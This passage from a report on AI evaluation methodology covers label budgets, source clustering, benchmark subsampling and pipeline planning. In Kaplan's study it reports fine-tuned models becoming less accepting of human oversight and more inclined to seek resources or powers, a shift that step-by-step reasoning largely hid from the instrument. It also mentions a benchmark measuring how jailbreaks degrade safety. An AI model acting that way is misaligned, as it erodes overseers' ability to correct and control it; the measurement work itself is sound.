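The ranking in the table ignores prices. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule for dividing money between cheap automated scores and expensive trusted labels. Each source's contribution to the variance is inversely proportional to the number bought, so the next dollar spent on a source reduces the variance by that contribution divided by the amount already spent on the source. The best split makes this ratio equal for both sources, which means the labels' share of the variance should equal their share of the budget.

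In the example, labels should therefore take 14 per cent of the budget. With 100 items and 100 labels, this is their share if an item costs about six times as much as a label, for instance $30 and $5. If experts charge $100 to write and check each item, the $5 labels take less than 5 per cent of the budget, and any extra money should go to labels first.

A poor scorer makes labels more valuable. With a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.70, the margin is 37.5 points. Doubling the items reduces it to 30.1, while doubling the labels reduces it to 34.7. Items still help more, but labels are the better purchase if an item costs more than about two and a half times as much as a label. Labels also become more valuable as the test grows. With the original scorer and 100 labels, a test of more than about 600 items from 120 programs would gain more from doubling the labels than from doubling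 the items.

The team also has to decide which answers to label. Lee and colleagues propose dividing labels adaptively between right and wrong answers to shorten the confidence interval. An even split is close to ideal for the fault-finding probe. But if the model's true accuracy were 5 per cent, as developers might hope when testing for a dangerous capability, about 97 per cent of the labels should go to wrong answers, because nearly all the uncertainty would come from how often the scorer accepts them. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) applies a similar idea to individual answers, using the expensive rater only when the rating is worth its cost.

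*Causal Judge Evaluation* used a smaller share of labels in its experiments than its own rule recommends. The judge was about 16 times cheaper than the trusted scorer, which was itself a stronger language model. Labelling 5 per cent of the answers still gave 94 per cent ranking accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of using the trusted scorer throughout. The paper also recommends labelling a larger share when evaluators compare many systems, because one calibration serves them all. Sharing a calibration is risky, though, since Fiedler showed that it can put two models in the wrong order.

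In Kaplan's study, the judge contributed only 8 per cent of the variance of a paired score, so adding prompts helped more than improving the judge would have. That figure measures how much the judge's rating changes when it rates the same text twice, so it does not capture any consistent bias towards one model.

### More sources or more problems

The calculation assumes a correlation of 0.3 between items from the same program. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested in November whether evaluators can estimate this correlation beforehand and use it to plan a test.

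Qiu used two benchmarks in which the source of each item is known. GSM-Symbolic consists of templates based on school arithmetic questions, each with many variants. One small mathematics model answered 20 variants of each of 250 templates, 64 times per variant. For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu took the public results of 129 AI systems on its 500 tasks, which come from 12 software repositories.

Qiu fixed the test size at 100 problems for GSM-Symbolic and 40 for SWE-bench, and varied only the number of sources. Qiu used part of the data as a pilot to estimate the correlation and predict how much the score would vary, then drew many tests from the rest and measured the actual variation. The GSM-Symbolic pilot shared no original questions with the rest of the data. The SWE-bench pilot used different systems from the rest but the same tasks.

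The table shows the results for 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. The ordinary 95 per cent intervals in the last column ignore clusters.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The correlation within a template was 0.74, so a model that solves one variant usually solves the others. With 20 templates, going from 5 to 10 variants of each would double the size of the test but reduce the standard deviation by only about 2 per cent.

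Tasks from the same SWE-bench repository were much less correlated, at 0.037. Even so, 40 tasks from only two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Drawing repositories with equal probability also gave small ones too much weight, which biased the average score downward by 3 to 4 points.

With these two correlations, the margin of the fault-finding probe would be 24.9 or 14.8 points. A team that guesses the correlation may therefore plan a test that is far too small.

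The usual design effect was too inaccurate for Qiu's predictions. It implied that a test with 10 templates would have 2.77 times the standard deviation of one with 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The test with 100 templates uses a large share of the available templates, so repeated draws overlap and vary less than the formula predicts. When Qiu allowed for this, the predicted ratio was 3.49. This adjustment is right for predicting how scores vary within a fixed pool, but it would be wrong for the fault-finding team because its claim extends to programs outside its collection.

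For the published interval, Qiu widens the ordinary interval by the plain design effect from the pilot. This raised coverage to 93 per cent for tests with 10 templates. Resampling the test's own templates reached only 85 per cent, because 10 templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Qiu's method failed for a scoring rule that gives credit if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage stayed at 76 per cent.

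### How large a pilot has to be

Small pilots often gave poor predictions. With 6 original questions in the GSM-Symbolic pilot, 90 per cent of predictions fell between 38 per cent too low and 20 per cent too high. With 15 questions, the range narrowed to between 11 per cent too low and 16 per cent too high. Using 24 questions hardly improved the predictions. Qiu recommends using several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

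Earlier results can replace a pilot. On SWE-bench, public results from 3 systems predicted the effect of using two repositories, with errors mostly between −11 and +13 per cent. With 20 systems, the errors were between −5 and +10 per cent.

A new pilot is harder to justify for a single test, because Qiu's took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 needed for a complete evaluation with 100 problems. It makes sense if the evaluator reuses the estimate for many models or versions. The fault-finding team can skip the pilot because its tuning set already contains 59 programs with five items each, well above Qiu's minimum.

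However, an estimate from one model may not suit another. The correlation mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the SWE-bench systems, so Qiu describes the prediction as applying to a typical system. The GSM-Symbolic results come from a single small model and could differ for a stronger one.

### Estimating a full score from a small subset

The fault-finding team has few items because they are expensive to write. Evaluators who use large public benchmarks have thousands of items and want to avoid running them all. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) cite a case in which evaluating one large model on HELM, a collection of tests, took 4,200 hours of processor time.

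*tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) found that 100 selected questions were enough to estimate a model's accuracy on the 14,000 questions of MMLU. The method uses earlier models' results to find groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, then picks one question to represent each group. Random sampling would need more than 400 questions to be as accurate.

That comparison split the models at random, so the new models resembled the old ones. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 items per new model. When old and new models came from the same group, fitting a regression to a random sample of items reduced the average error by 37 per cent compared with averaging the sample. When the new models were stronger than all the old ones, most methods, including this one, did no better than the simple average, though one method related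 to prediction-powered inference still helped modestly. The savings therefore mostly disappear when a new model is stronger than the old ones, which is usually the possibility an evaluator wants to test.

Small subsets also rank similar models unreliably. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025, *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*) measured how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. With 10 items, no method of selecting the subset reached that rate for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Separating similar models often took 250 items, and at that size random sampling was competitive with the more elaborate methods.

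Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, reached a similar conclusion from 70 benchmarks. A random fifth of the items estimated the full score with an average error of 2.1 points on text benchmarks and 3.7 on agent benchmarks. With 2 per cent of the items, the average errors were 7.4 and 13.3 points. Most random subsets gave estimates close to the full score, but a few were far off. Models tend to fail on the same items, so an easy subset raises all their estimated scores at once, and testing more models doesn't average this out.

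Ling and colleagues reduce the risk by drawing 128 random subsets and choosing the one on which five reference models score closest to their averages on a larger pool. With a fifth of the items, this lowered the error to 1.7 points on text benchmarks and 3.1 on agent benchmarks. It also beat random sampling when the new models were more recent than the reference models, while the methods that learn from past results did worse than random sampling. Those methods had only five earlier models to learn from in the main experiments, and they improved when given more.

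*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on others. For 27 recent models, the median error was 9.2 points when one score was known, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. A developer could use such predictions to decide which tests to run first. They are weak evidence about a new capability because they depend on the model's strengths following the pattern of earlier models.

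All this work estimates the score on a fixed benchmark. Even if the fault-finding team found 20 items that perfectly reproduced the score on all 100, the margin for faults in general would still be 19.2 points, because the full set comes from only 20 programs. The team would save a few model runs, which are probably the cheapest part of its probe.

### What to drop first

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which practices a poorly funded evaluator should prioritise and whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. Each of the five views suggests a different answer.

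Evaluators who prioritize the confidence interval would include as many independent sources as the budget allows and give up extra variants of the same source. Qiu's results support this choice when the variants are very similar. These evaluators have to justify the expense of narrowing the interval, but not the interval itself, because calculating one costs nothing.

Supporters of controls would accept fewer items to keep a do-nothing program and a set of known correct answers. Their best evidence is τ-bench, where the do-nothing program exposed a serious flaw without any model calls. Human baselines are much harder to justify on a small budget, and a null test that can show equivalence may need more items than the whole probe has.

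Trying fewer prompts on a separate tuning set is safer than having no tuning set at all. In the earlier example, choosing the best of 20 prompts on the reported items inflated the score by about 6 points. But cutting the tuning to protect the held-out set can be just as harmful, given the large elicitation gains that the UK AI Security Institute cites. For an evaluator looking for a dangerous capability, a badly elicited model may be a worse problem than a slightly inflated score.

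On the calibration view, evaluators should keep the human labels and, if the test is small, drop the automated scorer. The 13.7-point margin supports this. The Network also wants evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and calls this one of the most important differences from marking by hand.

Evaluators who put validity first would prefer 40 real faults to thousands of planted ones. But small validity checks can reveal only large problems, as the comparison with only 10 real faults showed.

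*Causal Judge Evaluation* assigns a cost to labels, and Qiu assigns one to sources, but neither estimates how much a missing control or a leaked item would distort the score. One practical argument for cutting the number of items first is that readers can see the loss in the wider interval. If the team skips the controls or the labels instead, the score may be wrong but will look just as precise.

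How far the team can cut depends on the decision. If the model had to find more than 30 per cent of planted faults, the team could stop at an interval of 66.7 plus or minus 19.2 points, which is entirely above that threshold. If a company required at least 65 per cent, even the 20 extra programs would not settle whether the model met the requirement.

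## Whether to prove the pipeline on one capability before extending it

Suppose the team with the fault-finding probe also wants to test whether the model can repair faults, write tests, trace a bug through several files and find security holes. The team could finish and check the fault-finding probe first, then reuse its pipeline for the others, or it could build all five probes at once.

Proving the pipeline on one capability first reduces wasted work, because a fault found after the team has extended the pipeline may force it to redo work on every probe that uses it. It also delays measurement of the other capabilities, some of which could be dangerous. If nobody notices a fault, the team may publish wrong scores, and how proving one probe first affects that risk depends on where the errors come from.

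### Faults that every probe shares

Probes built on the same pipeline share the code that calls the model, stores its answers, sends them to the scorer and calculates the interval. Suppose this code cuts off every answer after 300 words. A model that explains its reasoning before it names a line would lose many of its answers, and the team would probably notice this in the transcripts. A team with only one probe can change a setting and run the items again, but a team with seven has to rerun and re-mark them all, check whether the prompts it chose during tuning are still the best, and correct any scores it has published.

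In March 2026, METR corrected the time horizons of many models because of a single mistake. Kaplan's controls on speculative decoding exposed two bugs during development, before the bugs could distort the main results. A complete first probe can also include checks that the team lacks the resources to run for every capability, such as a null test with enough items to show equivalence.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to begin with small debugging runs on part of the data, alternate these with larger validation runs, and launch the full run only once they trust the configuration. It also recommends building the code from interchangeable modules, numbering each version so that results can be traced to it, and using established software such as Inspect or Moonshot to reduce the risk of errors from writing their own.

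That advice is about running a single evaluation and doesn't determine the order in which to build several. But the reasoning is similar, because a mistake is easier to fix when little work depends on it.

### Work that each capability needs for itself

Supporters of building several probes at once reply that much of the work can't be shared. Each item in the first probe has one known line as its answer, but a repair has no single right answer, and a good set of tests is even harder to define. Each new probe needs its own items, marking criteria and evidence of validity. The scorer's error rates were measured on answers about a single line, so they can't be used to judge how well it would mark repairs.

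Even a flaw in shared code can show up in one probe and barely appear in another. On τ-bench, the do-nothing program passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks but only 6 per cent of the shop tasks. An evaluator who had built the shop tasks first might have considered 6 per cent tolerable and used the same scoring rule for the airline tasks.

Calibration can differ between capabilities even when the code is the same, as a pipeline at Microsoft shows. *Who Belongs in the Eval Set?* (Sahu, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft chooses tests for agents that other companies build on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each company brings its own test questions, but Microsoft can keep only a limited number in its regression set, which it runs on every candidate release to check that nothing has broken. A classifier identifies which of about 30 capabilities a question tests and assigns each a confidence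 between 0 and 1. The pipeline then applies rules with six adjustable thresholds to determine whether to add the question.

Sahu and colleagues call per-capability calibration "the central tuning problem". In their worked example, a question must score at least 0.50 on a capability to count as a competent test of it. For some capabilities, such as the login method, the classifier looks up the answer in the agent's specification and assigns a confidence of 1. For others, such as producing output in a set format, it relies on a language model's judgement and its confidence is usually lower. The same threshold therefore never excludes a question that tests the login method but may exclude many that test output format.

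The paper's example has this difficulty. A new question scores 0.45 on output format, while the best question already in the set scores 0.30. The new question is below the threshold by the paper's definitions, yet in the example it fills a gap. A threshold of 0.40 for that capability would remove the contradiction. For now the pipeline uses the same cautious settings, based on a small pilot, for every capability. Sahu and colleagues want to learn separate settings from reviewers' corrections but haven't yet decided which corrections to trust.

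The other argument for building several probes at once is urgency. In early 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy called for proposals to test several dangerous capabilities, including automating AI research, carrying out cyberattacks and undermining human oversight. It preferred tests of a specific dangerous capability to tests of the general skills that precede it. It also pointed out that researchers did not understand how capabilities are related. If they did, a cheap test of one capability might show when an expensive test of another was worth running. Without that knowledge, a model's score at finding planted faults is weak evidence of how well it can find security holes.

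### A model of the costs

A simple model with invented numbers can show when it is better to prove one probe before building the others. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the pipeline contains a fault that would affect every probe, and that a complete first probe would have a 70 per cent chance of revealing such a fault. If the team finds the fault only after building the other probes, each of those takes two person-weeks to repair. Waiting for the first probe delays the others, and the team considers that delay as bad as losing three person-weeks of work.

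With n probes in total, proving one first saves on average:

0.4 × 0.7 × 2 × (n − 1) = 0.56 × (n − 1) person-weeks

With six probes, this comes to 2.8 person-weeks, slightly less than the time lost to the delay. With seven it comes to 3.4, so proving one first saves time overall when there are seven or more probes. If the first probe misses the fault, the team makes the same repairs under either plan, so those cases don't affect the comparison.

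| Change to the assumptions | Proving one first pays from |
|---|---|
| None | 7 probes |
| Chance of a shared fault is 20 per cent | 12 |
| Each repair takes 4 person-weeks | 4 |
| Each repair takes half a person-week | 23 |
| The delay is worth 1 person-week | 3 |
| The delay is worth 10 person-weeks | 19 |

Some of the Network's advice weakens the case for waiting. Established software lowers the chance of a shared fault. Modular code may make repairs quicker, because the team can replace one part and rerun everything, although it still has to check the new marks. A team with both could reasonably start several probes together, but one that is writing its own pipeline, or that needs experts to re-mark answers after every change, has more reason to wait.

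Another assumption in the model is that the delay does the same harm however many probes are waiting. This may be the weakest assumption, since the delay leaves more capabilities unmeasured when more probes are waiting. Suppose instead that each waiting probe adds a fixed amount of harm, measured in person-weeks. Proving the pipeline on one capability first saves 0.56 person-weeks per waiting probe, so it is worthwhile only if the harm per probe is less than that, however many are waiting. The threshold of seven then no longer applies, and the decision depends on how harmful it is to leave a typical capability unmeasured for a little longer.

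A clean first probe would also leave a 17 per cent chance of a shared fault, down from 40 per cent. Of 100 such pipelines, 40 would have a shared fault, which the first probe would reveal in 28 and miss in 12. The other 60 would be sound, so 72 first probes would look clean, including the 12 from faulty pipelines. A team that treats its pipeline as proven after a clean result may check the later probes less carefully, which would make wrong scores more likely.

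### Moving an instrument from quality to dispositions

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures dispositions using the method from the same author's preprint on speculative decoding, published a month earlier. Dispositions are a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down. Developers often change a model after its safety tests, for instance by training it further on medical or legal texts, which can unintentionally alter its dispositions.

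Much of the original method carried over. Kaplan again compares versions of a model on the same questions, uses two samples from an unchanged version as a null test, calculates how much of the noise comes from the scorer, and tests for equivalence. The null test worked. On the questions about self-interest, the two samples differed significantly for 2 of 40 versions, as expected by chance at a 5 per cent error rate.

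The scorer contributed only 2 to 16 per cent of the noise in the main comparisons so, as in the study of output quality, adding questions would improve precision more than using a better scorer.

Kaplan needed new positive controls. To create a known change in disposition, Kaplan trained two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The main one was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Kaplan compared each version with one trained only on correct advice, because any further training can change a model's behaviour.

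Kaplan also had to write new questions, and did so twice. A preliminary run covered seven dispositions with 47 questions, each in six wordings. Training on entirely harmful advice changed the overall score by only −2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. But the share of answers in which the model declined resources or powers it didn't need fell by about 18 points, and acceptance of human oversight fell by about 16.

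Kaplan chose these two dispositions for the main study and wrote 30 new questions for each. The largest of several noisy results is usually inflated by luck, and reusing the same questions would have kept part of that inflation in the main study. On the new questions, the drop for self-interest was 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. The preliminary estimate had an interval from about 7 to 30, so the two results are compatible. An evaluator who uses a pilot to decide which probes to build should therefore treat the pilot items as a tuning set and report results from other items.

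The most important result came from the setting that lets users switch off Qwen3.5-9B's step-by-step reasoning before it answers. The table shows how many percentage points less often the model gave the answer that showed no self-interest than the version trained only on correct advice did.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
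| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the instrument had passed its null test and detected the strongest positive control. Yet at a harmful share of 75 per cent, its 90 per cent interval for the change in score lay within 3 points of zero, so an evaluator could have concluded that the training had almost no effect. With reasoning off, the instrument measured a 30-point drop for the same model, and measurements of the model's internal activations also showed a large change. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, hid about four fifths of the drop at 75 per cent.

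The models in the study of output quality had no setting for turning reasoning on or off, so more checking there could not have exposed the problem. The controls correctly showed that the instrument worked with reasoning on, but they could not show that this was the only configuration worth testing. Kaplan now recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

Each disposition and setting needed its own measurement of precision. With reasoning on, the smallest change Kaplan's design could reliably detect was about 3 points for self-interest and about 15 points for refusals of harmful requests, which had 35 questions with one wording each. With reasoning off, the smallest detectable changes in a typical comparison were about 8 and 22 points. A team that planned its second probe using the margin of error from its first could easily make the second too small.

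The scorers also had faults that a study of output quality would not have revealed. The main scorer agreed with reviewers on 96 per cent of replies that took a clear position, but it also assigned a position to replies based on a misunderstanding of the question. A scorer for medical advice recognised only 77 per cent of the answers known to be harmful. A word list meant to detect when the model mentioned a test also counted cases where it was "evaluating" its options.

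The new study uses the earlier equivalence bound of 0.3 points and another of 5 percentage points as references, but this time Kaplan fixed neither before the measurements, which weakened a safeguard. Evaluators can reuse a pipeline's code without keeping to the rules they followed the first time.

### Pilots at MLCommons, NIST and PISA

MLCommons developed its safety tests in stages. Its AILuminate safety benchmark measures how models respond to ordinary and openly harmful requests. A later benchmark uses the same scoring standard to measure how much safety declines when someone tries to defeat a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how this later benchmark developed. Version 0.5 introduced the comparison between ordinary and adversarial prompts. Version 0.7 worked out definitions and selection rules but was not a benchmark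 release. Version 1.0 was the first to run the whole process, from choosing prompts to assigning final grades, and MLCommons plans to use the results to improve version 1.1.

In this harder setting, automated judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe. The history suggests that developing parts of a pipeline in separate stages does not replace running the whole pipeline. A team that wants to prove a pipeline on one capability should therefore run the probe for that capability through to a score with a confidence interval, even if the probe has few items.

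NIST took a broader approach in ARIA 0.1, the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme. It described the pilot as an effort "to fully exercise" the test environment. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested them in three scenarios: discussing a television series without revealing the plot, planning meals and planning trips. It used fixed prompts, human adversarial testing and ordinary human use.

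The scenarios were harmless substitutes for more serious problems, so NIST could try out its procedures without handling anything dangerous. For example, television spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information that an application should withhold (NIST, 2025). GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* adds that NIST chose impacts that could arise in many sectors, and that later versions will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept.

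The pilot revealed weaknesses in the shared procedures. NIST decided which questionnaire and annotation items measured which concept only after testing had finished, and now plans to do this while designing the evaluation. It has not yet added measures of uncertainty. The marking also needed work, as 29 per cent of the clear judgements on whether an application had broken its rules were "yes" in the uncalibrated annotations, compared with 18 per cent in the calibrated ones. The calibrated set is much smaller, so part of the difference may come from which conversations it covers.

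ARIA combines its results in a measurement tree, in which each level summarises the one below. The table shows three of the pilot's results on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The last row averages the three kinds of testing and is not in NIST's report.

| | Trip planning | Television | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Adversarial testing | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
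| Ordinary use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

Each overall score is the highest of the three results above it. For meal planning, the highest result came from a test with only eight fixed prompts, and averaging the three results would have lowered the overall score by about a third. This scoring rule is part of the shared analysis, so a poor choice would affect every later evaluation.

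NIST warns that scores from the same instrument are not comparable across different applications and tasks. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) adds that until measurement trees capture uncertainty better, they are more suitable for describing AI models than for comparing them directly. A score of 4 on one capability is therefore not necessarily equivalent to a 4 on another, even if the same code produced both.

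The pilot was also slow. The draft *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) dates from June 2024, and the report appeared 17 months later. According to NIST, a planning manual for evaluations of the same type followed in September 2026. A private team could probably move faster, but a delay could clearly take up more than three person-weeks.

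Educational testing has a longer tradition of pilots. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares the skills of 15-year-olds across countries, normally holds a field trial a year before its main survey. The trial tests the procedures, translations and new questions, and the organisers can drop questions that work badly. PISA has run since 2000 and still tries out new questions in each round. It tries out several subjects in the same trial, so its practice is better evidence for piloting every new test than for finishing one subject before starting the next.

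None of these projects built the same set of probes both ways, so they don't show whether starting with one capability produces better scores for the same money. Kaplan's work shows that a method can transfer, but that its questions, precision and settings need new checks. MLCommons and NIST show that a pilot can expose weaknesses before an evaluator extends a programme, although NIST's pilot covered three scenarios at once. An evaluator has to estimate the costs in the model from experience, and fairly small differences in those estimates can change which approach is better.

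### How long a probe remains useful

A delay also uses up part of a probe's useful life. Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, it declared the tier saturated because the best models were too good for the test to measure further progress. Scores on other difficult tests have also risen quickly. Open Philanthropy noted in early 2025 that the best score on GPQA Diamond had risen from 56 to 87.7 per cent, while experts with doctorates had scored 69.7 per cent.

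The progress of AI models determines when a test saturates, so a probe finished later is useful for less time. Suppose models will saturate a planned set of items 14 months from now, and each probe takes six months to build. If the team builds all its probes at once, the probes will be useful for eight months. If it finishes one before starting the rest, the rest will be useful for only two. Open Philanthropy expected its grants to run for six months to two years, so a six-month build is realistic for a demanding test.

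Tier 4 also shows the danger of rushing. Epoch AI corrected the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, 11 months after it launched the tier, so the corrected version was in use for only about three months before it was saturated. The errors were in the problems and solutions, so proving the software on another subject would not have found them. Independent mathematicians might have found them by checking a sample before the launch.

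Short lifetimes make a reusable pipeline more valuable. If a team has to replace its items every year or so, it will use the same code, logging and analysis for many more probes than it first planned. Two capabilities with four editions each make eight probes, which is enough in the model to make it worthwhile to prove the pipeline on one first. Later editions will still bring new problems, because the team also has to make the items harder, which may require new marking criteria or different tools.

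A test of whether a model can do something at all stops being useful once every leading model can do it. A test that compares a model before and after an update, as Kaplan's does, remains useful as long as scores are far enough from the top of the scale to move in both directions. A team can therefore wait longer before building this second kind of probe.

### Mixed plans

A team can finish one probe while specialists write about ten items for each of the other capabilities and run them through the same pipeline. From these pilots, the team would learn early whether the pipeline can handle long answers, tools or items with several right answers. The item writers would also have work to do during the wait. If this reduces the work lost to the delay from three person-weeks to one, finishing one probe first becomes worthwhile at three probes instead of seven, provided the pilots themselves take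 little work.

Small pilots can also give an early warning. If a model solves 8 of 10 security items, the Wilson interval runs from 49 to 94 per cent, enough to show that the capability deserves attention. A score of 0 is much less informative, because the interval extends to 28 per cent and the team may not yet have found a good prompt. A pilot of this size can help the team decide what to build next, but it can't show that a dangerous capability is absent. It is also too small to plan the full probe precisely, since Qiu recommends at least 15 sources for estimating the correlation between items. However, Messing got the same broad advice from a pilot one eighth the size of the full run.

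Alternatively, the team could start with two complete probes that differ as much as possible. The fault-finding probe uses short programs, one attempt and a language model as scorer. It would pair well with a probe in which an agent repairs software with tools and a program checks the result. If each probe had an independent 70 per cent chance of revealing a shared fault, there would be a 91 per cent chance that at least one did. If neither revealed a fault, the chance that a shared one existed would fall to about 6 per cent, compared with 17 per cent after a single clean probe.

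With ten probes planned and the same delay, starting with such a pair saves 5.8 person-weeks of repairs on average, compared with 5.0 for a single first probe. The advantage depends on how much the two probes differ in the faults they reveal. If they always reveal or miss the same faults, the pair saves only 4.5 person-weeks, because the team has built a second probe that may need repair without improving its chance of finding the fault. Two probes that both use short code questions would come close to this case.

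The team could also start building several probes at once but publish no scores until one complete probe has passed its controls and each of the others has passed a few quick checks of its own, such as scoring a program that does nothing and a set of known correct answers. It might still have to redo some work, but it would be less likely to publish wrong scores. If an early result suggests a dangerous capability, the team could tell the developer privately at once, giving the result's confidence interval and a list of the checks it hasn't yet done.
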